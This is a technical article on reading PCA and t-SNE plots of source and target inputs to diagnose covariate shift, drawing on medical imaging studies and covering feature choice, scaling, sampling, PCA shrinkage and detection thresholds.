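# Using PCA and t-SNE plots to diagnose covariate shift, and what they show about classifier accuracy

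## Covariate shift and the questions a plot of inputs is asked to answer

A classifier learns from one collection of inputs and then works on another. When the two collections contain different kinds of input, but the right label for any given input stays the same, statisticians call the difference covariate shift ("covariates" are input variables). People who run classifiers want to know about such differences before they rely on a model in a new setting. They often check by plotting every input as a dot on a two-dimensional chart, with one colour for the training inputs and another for the new ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) and t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) are two widely used methods for making the chart.

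In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model trained on NIH X-rays scored 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH.

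The loss can look much worse when measured by plain accuracy. *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, describes a model that was trained on children's chest X-rays from Guangzhou and then applied, without retraining, to images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The model still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it correctly identified only 59.4% of the normal X-rays.

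The source is the set of inputs used for training, and the target is the set of inputs the classifier receives in deployment. Either term can also refer to the distribution those inputs come from. The accuracy gap is accuracy on source test data minus accuracy on target data. For the Guangzhou model, it is 18.4 percentage points.

An X-ray at the resolution Zech and colleagues used has about 50,000 pixels, and raw pixels are poorly suited to plotting. Analysts therefore often plot an embedding, which is the vector of numbers a model computes for an input. They commonly take it from the layer just before a network's output. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, using a network already trained on a large collection of photographs.

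### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The probability of meeting a given input together with a given label splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, which a classifier tries to estimate. A scatter plot of inputs shows only samples from P(x).

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, where the images look different but the correct labels follow the same rule. Accuracy can still fall, because the training data may not determine that rule in the region where the new inputs lie. *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning* (Kamrud, Borghetti and Schubert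 Kabban, 2021) illustrates a case in which the true boundary between two classes is a cubic curve. Several simpler curves separate the training points equally well, but a model that learns one of them will perform poorly on inputs farther from the training data.

Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces such changes to revised diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions, none of which need alter the images.

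Label shift is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored the other way, as P(y) P(x|y). The class proportions P(y) change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. A hospital that sees more pneumonia in winter than in summer has label shift, provided pneumonia looks the same in both seasons.

The name is a little misleading, because label shift also changes both factors of the original equation, as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. Suppose a certain shadow is twenty times as common on films of patients with pneumonia as on films of patients without it. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films in the study showed pneumonia, a film with that shadow would have a 91% chance of being a pneumonia case. At NIH, where 1.2% did, the chance would be just under 20%. The mix of films also differs between the two hospitals, so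 a plot of inputs can show label shift, which a reader can easily mistake for covariate shift.

When a classifier moves between real hospitals, several kinds of shift can occur together. The Mount Sinai and NIH datasets differed in patient age as well as pneumonia rates, with an average age of 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. NIH's labels came from a language-processing system with handcrafted rules, while Mount Sinai's came from a statistical model fitted to 405 hand-labelled reports. "Pneumonia" may therefore not have meant quite the same thing in the two datasets, though the study does not measure how much this mattered.

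Authors often use the term "covariate shift" loosely, for cases where P(y|x) may have changed as well. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects published definitions. Most hold P(y|x) fixed, but one defines covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), and another paper contains two definitions that are not equivalent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues propose limiting the term to problems where the input causes the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud. Under that rule, much of medical diagnosis cannot have covariate shift, because the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the input). Usage has not settled since, and Dombrowski and colleagues still found several names for the same idea.

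Dombrowski and colleagues classify a change of scanner as covariate shift, while Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call it acquisition shift. The separate name seems safer because a new scanner can change P(y|x) even if doctors diagnose as before. If it renders healthy tissue the way the old one rendered diseased tissue, the same pattern of pixels should now get a different label. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a thesis that treats "covariate shift" and "domain shift" as synonyms, acknowledges that P(y|x) may be stable for only some of the input features.

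Whether it is reasonable to assume that P(y|x) stays fixed depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that most shifts in computer vision are in P(x), because people label images consistently, while most shifts in tabular data are in P(y|x), because important variables are often missing. Someone plotting household incomes therefore has less reason to make this assumption than someone plotting photographs of cats.

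### The two-colour plot

PCA can plot high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The horizontal axis is the direction along which the points vary most, and the vertical axis is the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Both axes are weighted sums of the original features, so an analyst can check which features contribute most to each. PCA also gives the share of the total variation that the plot keeps. Kamrud and colleagues kept 72% to 73% of the variation in two dimensions when they applied PCA to drivers' EEG recordings.

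t-SNE gives up fixed axes. It arranges the points so that inputs which were close neighbours in the original space tend to be neighbours on the page, and the result often looks like a map of islands. Directions on the map have no meaning. The size of an island and the distance between two islands may have none either, and a second run from a different random start can produce a different map. Kamrud and colleagues advise readers to attend only to the number of clusters and to how the training and test data fall among them.

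Analysts usually project source and target points onto the same plot and colour them by origin. Kamrud and colleagues made two such plots with PCA, using recordings from twelve drivers. In the first, they drew the test set at random from all the drivers' recordings, and the blue test points spread among the red training points. In the second, they held out one driver entirely, and the blue points clustered in one area. They call two colours separate when most points have mostly neighbours of their own colour and there is a clear boundary with little or no overlap.

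Karl Pearson described PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it in the 1930s. Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000, and Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. The two-colour t-SNE figure then spread through domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that tries to make a model trained on source data work on target data, usually without target labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), an early example, reports that overlap in such figures was associated with successful adaptation.

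The figure became routine within a few years. *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) calls t-SNE a popular method, but warns that the maps depend on a random procedure and on the chosen settings, and draws only qualitative conclusions from them. *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation* (2019) follows the set-up of three earlier papers. The colour scheme varies between papers, with source points blue and target points red in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) and the reverse in *MADAN* (2020).

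Papers also began to treat these plots as stronger evidence. *MADAN* compares plots from before and after adaptation, and infers from the target points becoming harder to distinguish that the classifier works well on the target. *Deep Spherical Manifold Gaussian Kernel for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) offers its own pair of plots as an intuitive presentation of "adaptation performance". Benchmark researchers can safely use plots this way because they hold target labels in reserve and can score the classifier directly. A hospital with a new scanner usually lacks those labels and has only the plot to judge by.

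### Four questions

People look at the two-colour plot with at least four questions in mind, and often do not separate them:

1. Do the source and target inputs differ?
2. By how much?
3. Has some transformation removed the difference?
4. Will the classifier still be accurate on the target?

The plot shows only samples from the two input distributions. Even two batches of films from the same hospital will never match exactly, so the analyst needs some idea of how much mismatch chance alone would produce to judge whether the distributions differ.

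The size of a difference between two datasets depends on what one measures. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system from the film alone, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. By that measure, the two sets barely overlap. But the features that identified a film's origin included the small markers technicians use to show left and right, which have nothing to do with lungs, so even a nearly total difference can be of little medical interest.

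To check whether a transformation has worked, we compare the data before and after it. Overlap alone is not a sufficient test, because a transformation that sends every input to the same point produces perfect overlap but a useless classifier.

Accuracy is a different sort of question, because it involves y. Neither PCA nor t-SNE uses class labels to place the points, and for the target there are usually none to use: Castro and colleagues note that data arriving after deployment come without verified annotations, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess. Nor does a visible difference settle the matter. The network that named hospitals almost never mistook an NIH film for one from elsewhere, and yet the pneumonia classifier trained at NIH scored 0.725 on the Indiana films, not significantly below its 0.750 at home. (This is weak evidence of safety, since only 39 of the Indiana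 films showed pneumonia and the confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807.)

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give two one-dimensional examples that show the difficulty precisely. The source inputs form two bell curves with variance 0.5, centred at −2 and 2, and the probability of class 1 rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0. Calculations from those curves show that a classifier with its boundary at zero is right on more than 99% of source inputs.

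In the covariate shift example, the centres move to −1 and 1 and the labelling rule stays the same. A plot of the inputs would show the move. The boundary at zero is still the best one, but accuracy drops to about 94% because more inputs now fall near zero, where the label is uncertain.

In the concept-shift example, the inputs stay where they were and the rule changes, so that class 1 occupies a band centred on zero. The source and target inputs now overlap perfectly, but the same classifier is right exactly half the time, because whatever fraction of inputs it gets right on one side of zero, it gets wrong on the other. Accuracy therefore falls to chance when the plot shows no shift, though it drops by only about five points when the plot looks alarming.

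Inferring accuracy from the plot therefore requires further assumptions or data. One option is to assume that P(y|x) is the same in the source and target data, and that the classifier has learned it well enough in the regions where the target inputs lie. The positions of the points cannot support this assumption, but knowledge of how the data arose can, for instance that the same radiologists applied the same criteria at both sites. The other option is to use additional data, most directly a labelled sample of target inputs.

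## Choosing the samples and the features to plot

Before running PCA or t-SNE to make a two-colour plot, the analyst chooses which inputs to include and which numbers represent each one. Either choice can create an apparent gap between source and target, or hide a real one.

### Which features to plot

An analyst can plot the raw inputs, the classifier's last hidden layer, an earlier layer, or the embeddings from a general model trained on other data. Raw inputs work well for tables of measurements, where each column has a meaning, but badly for images, because the distance between two images is calculated pixel by pixel. Shifting an X-ray slightly to one side can put it farther from the original than adding a small tumour would.

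Training can shrink some differences between inputs and enlarge others in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. For example, a toy network might have two input features, *a* (a sign of disease) and *b* (the scanner's brightness), and compute *h* = 10*a* in its last hidden layer. If target inputs exceed source inputs by 0.1 in *a* and by 5 in *b*, a plot of the raw features shows a large gap, nearly all of it due to brightness. A plot of *h* shows only the difference in *a*, enlarged from 0.1 to 1.

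Trained networks can come close to this. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, in which all the inputs of a class end up at almost the same point in the last layer. A network can also map unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. A plot of that layer would then show overlap even if the new inputs looked very different from the familiar ones.

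Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that classifiers trained on a single kind of image are especially prone to this. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help predict its label, so training does not reward keeping that information. They prove that an ideally compressed representation keeps none of it. Real networks compress less, but the effect was still large in their experiments. They set detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured how many images from unrelated domains were also accepted. The rate was 38.9% with a network fine-tuned on the single domain and 0.9% with the frozen features of a general pretrained model. However, the pretrained features were worse at catching new classes within the same domain, accepting 79.7% of those images, compared with 61.8% for the fine-tuned network.

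Earlier layers of a network can keep distinctions that later layers lose. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) presents t-SNE maps of successive layers in a network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two clusters, one of purses with raised handles and the other of clutches and satchels. By about layer 91 the clusters had joined, and by around layer 163 or 173, near the end of the network, they appeared to have merged. The network still labelled 983 of 1,000 test bags correctly. If the source photographs had all been purses and the target photographs all clutches, a plot of an early layer would show the change, but a plot of the last layer might not.

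Two plots of the same data can therefore show different patterns. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) passed the same chest X-rays through a disease classifier and a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. This one was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Men and women differed significantly along each of the first four PCA axes of the foundation model's features, but there was no evidence of a difference along any of the first four axes of the classifier's features.

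The classifier's features may still have encoded the patients' sex. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that new output layers trained on the frozen features of several disease classifiers could predict age, race and sex. Such information can lie in directions with too little variation to appear in the first few PCA axes.

Features from a general model trained without labels seem to be the best single choice for detecting a change in the inputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared five encoders (networks that turn an image into an embedding) in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), using a statistical test instead of plots. When they cut the share of women in a set of chest X-rays from 44% to 25%, the test missed the change with the disease classifier's own encoder, even in large samples,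 and with an encoder trained on labelled everyday photographs. With encoders trained without labels, the test detected an average of 85% of changes in the sex ratio from 250 test images, and all of them from 1,000. The test used 32 principal components, so a two-dimensional plot of the same features may well miss some of these changes.

The classifier's last layer is also worth plotting, because a difference between the samples can affect the classifier's output only if it reaches that layer.

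### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and general embeddings can strongly reflect these differences. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) describe testing ten pathology foundation models in late 2024 on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. They chose five medical centres and five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach). For each of the 20 available combinations of centre and cancer type, they randomly selected ten slides and took ten small patches from each, for a total of 2,000 patches.

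When each model's t-SNE map was coloured by cancer type, the points formed loose groups. Colouring the same points by centre generally showed tighter groups, with almost perfect separation for a model named Phikon-v2. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, identified the centre from the full embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model. For Phikon-v2, it identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

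The study's design may inflate these figures. Five of the 25 combinations of tissue and centre had no slides, so knowing the tissue helps to narrow down the centre. For example, no liver or lung patches came from the Greater Poland Cancer Center. De Jong and colleagues also do not state whether they kept patches from the same slide together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If patches from one slide ended up in both sets, some of the accuracy may come from recognising individual slides.

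Another of their results avoids the problem of missing combinations by using only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres supplied slides. They examined patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had misclassified. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for the error would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the patch.

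Newer models have the signature too. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 pathology models on the Camelyon dataset and recovered the centre with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each centre) of 0.91 to 1.00. A model trained on everyday images also scored 0.91, so the signature does not depend on training with pathology slides. But tissue type outweighed the signature in 13 of the 20 models, where a typical patch lay closer to patches of the same tissue type from other centres than to patches of the other type from its own centre. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas, likewise found two models whose embeddings followed biology more than stain or scanner. Further training can weaken the signature, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner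 bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports for every model in its comparison.

Almost any two hospitals may separate in some model's embedding, so separation alone is weak evidence that a new hospital is unusual. If the source data come from several hospitals, giving each its own colour lets the reader check whether the target hospital is further from them than they are from one another.

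### Scaling the features

Suppose an analyst plots patient records with three uncorrelated columns: weight in grams, height in millimetres and age in years. Their standard deviations are 12,000, 100 and 15. PCA ranks directions by variance, so the first axis is almost purely weight and the second almost purely height. The plot therefore leaves out age almost entirely, and the target patients could all be 15 years older without any visible change. t-SNE has the same weakness because it starts from distances between points, and a difference of 100 grams in weight adds more to the distance than a difference of 30 years in age.

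The usual remedy is to standardise each feature, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With two sets of data, the analyst has to decide whose mean and standard deviation to use. The safe choice is to apply the source's to both:

z = (x − source mean) / source standard deviation

Say a feature has mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in the source, and mean 70 and standard deviation 20 in the target. On the source's scale, the target has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so both changes stay visible. If the analyst standardises each set by its own statistics, both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the shift has gone before anyone draws the plot. Only differences in the shape of the distributions, or in how features vary together, can still show. This can happen by accident, for example when a preprocessing script runs separately on each folder of files. (Statistics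 from the pooled data are also safe, since both sets then go through the same formula.)

If a feature hardly varies in the source, its source standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a trivial change in the target into a very large one. Such features need checking by hand.

Some people standardise each set separately to bring the two together. If the sets then overlap in the plot, that doesn't show that they were similar beforehand or that the classifier will benefit. In one experiment, Kamrud and colleagues replaced each EEG value with 1 if it exceeded the driver's median for that feature, and with 0 otherwise. The clusters by driver disappeared from the t-SNE plots, but accuracy on unseen drivers did not change significantly. A second transformation raised accuracy, but it used class labels to decide how far to move each driver's data, so it can't be applied to an unlabelled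 target.

### Which inputs to include

Equal numbers of source and target points make a plot much easier to read. Suppose 10,000 source points and 200 target points come from the same distribution. On average, about 98% of any point's neighbours will be source points, so the source can look separate from the target even though there is no shift. With equal numbers, about half the neighbours would be source points on average. The larger set also mainly determines the PCA axes, which may leave out variation that occurs only in the smaller set. The simplest solution is to draw 200 source points at random.

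Duplicate images can make the shift look larger or smaller than it is. Copies of one image within the target set form a tight clump of a single colour, which looks like a new kind of input. An image that appears in both sets puts a source point on top of a target point, which exaggerates the overlap.

Several records from one person behave like near-duplicates. Kamrud and colleagues found that EEG data mostly clustered by participant in t-SNE plots, so 500 target recordings from five people may form five clusters that reflect the people rather than the new setting. Plotting one record per person avoids this. Glocker and colleagues repeated their X-ray analysis with one scan per patient, and their conclusions did not change.

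*EEG connectivity features associated with fibromyalgia revealed by machine learning* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has several of these problems. The study compared 184 patients with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, with 279 healthy people. Li and colleagues cut each recording into five sections, selected five features that distinguished the groups well, and drew a t-SNE map in which the groups separated clearly. Some separation was to be expected from features chosen this way. Plotting five sections per person also makes the sample look larger than 463 people. The most serious problem is that patients and healthy people were recorded with different amplifiers of the same model, so the map cannot show how much of the separation comes from the illness and how much from the equipment. Li and colleagues also tested the features on a second dataset, in which both groups were recorded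 with the same type of device, and describe the results as promising.

### Class proportions

Label shift alone can make two sets look different. Suppose healthy and diseased inputs form two separate islands, and within each class the source and target follow the same distribution. The source is half healthy and half diseased, while the target is 90% healthy. An analyst plots 1,000 points from each:

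| Island | Source points | Target points | Target's share of the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 500 | 900 | 64% |
| Diseased | 500 | 100 | 17% |

Target points outnumber source points in one cluster and are sparse in the other. If the clusters are centred at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis, the average source point is at 0 and the average target point is at −1.6. But only the class proportions differ, so a classifier that is equally accurate on both classes would be equally accurate on the source and target data.

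If the samples are labelled, colouring them by class shows that the apparent shift comes from a difference in class proportions. The analyst can plot the healthy and diseased points separately, still distinguishing source from target. In each plot, the two sets occupy the same region with the same pattern of density. The apparent shift also disappears when the analyst draws 100 points of each class from each set.

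We may still be able to estimate the class proportions without target labels. Roschewitz and colleagues do this from the classifier's outputs, resample the source to match, and compare the two sets again. They attribute the difference to class proportions if it disappears, and to some other change in the inputs if it remains. With 1,000 test images, their procedure correctly identified simulated changes in proportions 95% of the time on average, and 85% of the time when the inputs had changed as well. The mixed case is harder partly because a new scanner can alter the classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease rates. Aligning two sets with different class proportions can also push inputs of one class onto another.

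### Control plots

Two extra plots give the reader something to judge the main one against, provided they use the same features, scaling, sample sizes and settings.

One control is to plot half of the source data against the other half. Nothing has shifted between the halves, so any separation comes from chance. The split should be by patient, because records from the same person in both halves would make them overlap more than two independent groups do. The control is worth repeating with several random splits. If the main plot shows no more separation than these plots, it gives no evidence of a shift. Formal tests for shift need the same check. When Roschewitz and colleagues ran their tests on samples with no shift, the false alarm rate was about 5%, as intended, for most datasets. It was somewhat higher for mammograms, where the classes were very unequal and small samples differed more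 by chance.

The other control introduces a shift of known size. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the proportion of chest X-rays that came from one of two scanners. An analyst with only one scanner could brighten half of the source images by 10%, then by 20%, and note when the brightened and unaltered images begin to separate in the plot. The analyst has to brighten the raw images and run them through the model again, because the difference may be lost in the model. If brightening by 10% produces no visible separation, good overlap in the main plot cannot rule out a change of that size.

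### Overplotting

When a plot has thousands of points, many dots cover others. Plotting software often draws all of one colour and then all of the other on top. If source and target overlap perfectly, the reader may see almost only the second colour.

Transparency helps up to a point. If each dot has opacity α, a stack of n dots has opacity 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 0.1, ten stacked dots are 65% opaque and fifty are 99.5% opaque, so dense regions look solid again. The drawing order still matters, because the dots on top contribute more colour than those beneath.

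Shuffling the source and target points together before drawing them keeps one colour from consistently covering the other. Smaller dots also help, as do side-by-side panels with identical axes. For very dense data, curves may be clearer than dots. Glocker and colleagues drew a curve for each group along each axis, and scaled the curves separately so that differences in group size would not affect the comparison. Readers of a published scatter plot can look for the source colour in the densest regions, and should be cautious if they find only the target colour. If they have the data, they can redraw the figure with the drawing order reversed and see whether their impression changes.

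## Drawing and reading a PCA plot of source and target

Once the analyst has chosen and scaled the features, a PCA plot takes five steps:

1. Subtract each feature's mean, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of centred features i and j. The diagonal holds the variances.
3. Find the two eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a direction of length 1, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the points along that direction.
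4. Project each centred point onto the two eigenvectors. The two resulting numbers, called scores, are its coordinates on the plot.
5. Divide the sum of the two eigenvalues by the sum of all of them, and print this share of variance on the plot.

Suppose three features have variances of 5, 5 and 0.01. The first two have a covariance of 4, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The eigenvalues are then 9, 1 and 0.01, so a plot of the first two axes keeps 99.9% of the variance. The first axis is 0.71 times the sum of the first two features, and the second is 0.71 times their difference. A point 3 above the mean on the first feature and 1 above it on the second has scores of 2.8 and 1.4.

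The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so a plot and its mirror image are equivalent. Both axes should use the same scale, because otherwise the second axis looks as important as the first.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists outside computer science use linear projections such as PCA much more often than t-SNE, and that misreadings of projections are common.

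### Fitting on the source, the target or both

The first three steps fit the axes. The fourth can project any points onto them, including points not used in the fit, so the analyst has to decide which points to fit the axes on.

Fitting PCA on the source alone gives the directions in which the source varies most. Suppose the target in the example above differs from the source only in the third feature, where it is 5 higher, a shift of fifty standard deviations. The source-fitted plot leaves out the third feature, so the two sets overlap perfectly. A plot can therefore keep 99.9% of the source's variance and still miss a shift this large.

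Fitting PCA on the target alone does not help here, because the target varies in the same directions as the source. It would help if the target varied much more than the source along the third feature, for example because a fault affected some of the new images.

Fitting on the pooled data does reveal the shift, because the gap between the two means adds to the variance. From the covariance formula in *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022), the extra variance in the direction of the gap is

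q(1 − q)δ²

where q is the target's share of the points and δ is the distance between the means. With equal numbers this is δ²/4, so the variance of the third feature rises from 0.01 to 6.26. The feature becomes the second axis, and the plot shows two separate bands.

With 10,000 source points and 200 target points, the extra variance is only 0.48, so the third feature drops back to third place and disappears from the plot. Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain why PCA does badly in such cases in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*. The covariance matrix is an average over all pairs of points, and a pair from the same group gives no information about the distance between groups. Only about 4% of pairs here contain one point from each set.

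Fitting PCA to pooled data with equal numbers of source and target samples therefore seems the better default for finding a shift. Fitting it to the source data alone is more useful for monitoring, because the axes stay fixed and the analyst can add each month's target data to the same plot.

### Why new points shrink toward the centre

When there are many features, a PCA plot fitted to the source can also suggest a shift where there is none. In *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*, Lee, Zou and Wright (2010) simulated 100 points with 5,000 features each, drawn from three groups, and fitted PCA to them. They then projected 100 new points from the same three groups. The new points lay much closer to the centre, although nothing had shifted. They estimated that the new scores were about 47% as large as the fitted ones on the first axis and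 33% on the second.

This happens because the first PCA axis is the direction in which the fitted points spread out the most. With thousands of features and few points, that direction partly follows the random noise in those particular points. New points have different noise, which does not line up with the axis, so their scores are smaller in magnitude on average.

For large samples, Lee and colleagues derive the ratio of new scores to fitted ones:

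shrinkage factor = (λ − 1) / (λ − 1 + d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of fitted points, and λ is the true variance along the component, scaled so that each remaining noise direction has variance 1. The formula applies only if λ is greater than 1 + √(d/n). With 512 features and λ = 5, the factor is 0.89 for 1,000 fitted points and 0.61 for 200.

They also found the effect in genetic data from 178 people of northern and western European or Tuscan ancestry, with 100,183 markers per person. They removed one person at a time, refitted the axes and projected that person as a new point. The projected scores on the first axis were about 32% as large as the same people's scores when they were included in the fit.

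On a two-colour plot, shrinkage makes the target look like a smaller cloud inside the source, with its classes closer together, so a reader might conclude that the target is less varied or harder to classify. Fitting the axes on part of the source and plotting the target against the rest avoids this problem. Held-out source points shrink as much as target points would if nothing had shifted, so any remaining difference needs another explanation. The points used to fit the axes can be shown in pale grey in the background or left out.

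If the plot uses the classifier's own embeddings, the held-out points should also be absent from the classifier's training data, because a network may embed its training inputs differently from new ones.

Lee and colleagues also propose correcting the new scores by dividing them by an estimated shrinkage factor. This worked well in their simulation, but it assumes that all but a few of the true eigenvalues are equal. Comparing with held-out points does not require that assumption.

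A pooled plot avoids this problem because PCA fits the axes to both sets. PCA also does not use the colours, so if source and target have the same distribution, colouring the points by origin is no different from colouring them at random.

The feature weights on each axis need more caution. In the most extreme setting that Lee and colleagues simulated, with 500 times as many features as points, the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true first axes was only about 0.38, where 1 means the same direction. The scores of the points used to fit the PCA still had a correlation of about 0.96 with their true scores. The points can therefore be in roughly the right places on the plot even when the feature weights are mostly noise.

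### What separation and overlap imply

Suppose the analyst has fixed the axes, and 70% of the held-out source points but only 20% of the target points fall to the left of some vertical line. Whether a point falls there depends only on a weighted sum of its original features, so the line also divides the original feature space into two regions. The probability of the region corresponding to the left side is about 0.5 higher under the source distribution than under the target distribution.

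The largest difference of this kind, over all regions, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In this example it must be at least about 0.5.

The same argument works for any region B of the plot. Let A be the set of all inputs that land in B. The probability of landing in B is simply the probability of A, so every difference between the plotted distributions is also a difference between the original ones. It follows that

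TV(plotted source, plotted target) ≤ TV(source, target)

Any mapping chosen without using the plotted points, such as a fixed PCA projection or a network that turns images into embeddings, can hide a difference between the source and target distributions but can't create one. So if held-out source and target points separate on a PCA plot of embeddings by more than chance would produce, the images themselves come from different distributions.

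The percentages are estimates from samples, and trying many lines and keeping the one that separates the points best overstates the difference. A simple precaution is to choose the line using half of the points and calculate the percentages from the other half.

The inequality does not guarantee that source and target overlap in the original space when they overlap on the plot. In the three-feature example, the total variation distance is 0 on the source-fitted plot and almost exactly 1 in the original space. A two-dimensional plot of a 512-dimensional embedding omits 510 directions.

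### How large a shift must be to appear

Pooling the data helps only if the shift is large enough for PCA to detect. Suppose we pool n points with d features, half from the source and half from the target. Within each set, the variance is 1 in every direction, and the two means are δ apart. Each mean is δ/2 from their midpoint, so the pooled variance along the line joining them is 1 + δ²/4. The pooled variance is 1 in every direction perpendicular to that line.

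With unlimited data, PCA would choose that line as its first axis, however small the shift. In a finite sample, some directions have a large variance by chance. For d = 512 and n = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue is about 2.9 even with no shift and a true variance of 1 in every direction.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found how large a true variance must be to stand out from this noise. When d and n are both large, it has to exceed 1 + √(d/n). For the two groups here, that means

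δ²/4 > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the first axis gives essentially no information about the direction of the shift. With d = 512 and n = 1,000, √(d/n) is 0.716, so the threshold for δ is about 1.7.

Their proof is for complex-valued Gaussian data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, prove the same threshold for real data, Gaussian or not. The theory seems to work for datasets of modest size. In one of their simulations, with 100 features and 200 points, the largest eigenvalue was 4.66, close to the predicted 4.67.

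*Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) applied the threshold to genetic data from two populations of equal size. In its simulations, PCA found no significant evidence of two populations below the threshold and usually very strong evidence above it. The paper shows that the smallest detectable genetic difference depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of markers, so adding markers helps. Although a larger d makes detection harder in the formula above, new markers usually differ slightly between the populations too, so δ² grows along with d, whereas extra features that carry no shift only add noise.

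In this setting, Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* that below the same threshold, no method that ignores the points' origin can sort them into their two groups better than chance. Their calculation uses techniques from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous.

A shift just above the threshold is still hard to see, because the first axis points only partly along it. The formula that Lee and colleagues give for the angle between the fitted and true axes yields the following distances for d = 512 and n = 1,000:

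| Distance between the true means (δ) | Distance between the two centres along the first axis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.7 |

Two equal bell curves merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The plot would therefore show two distinct clouds only when δ is above about 2.6, though a smaller offset might still be visible from the colours.

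A test that uses the colours can detect much smaller shifts. Suppose δ = 1, well below the threshold, and each set has 500 points. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two sample means divided by 0.004, the sampling variance of the difference in means for each feature. With no shift, the statistic averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so a value above about 566 is significant at the 5% level. With δ = 1, it averages 762 with a standard deviation of 45. The test would miss the shift only if the statistic fell more than four standard deviations below this average, so detection is nearly certain. The test is more sensitive because it uses each point's origin and adds up the squared differences in means across all 512 features, whereas PCA has to recover the direction of the shift without using the points' origins.

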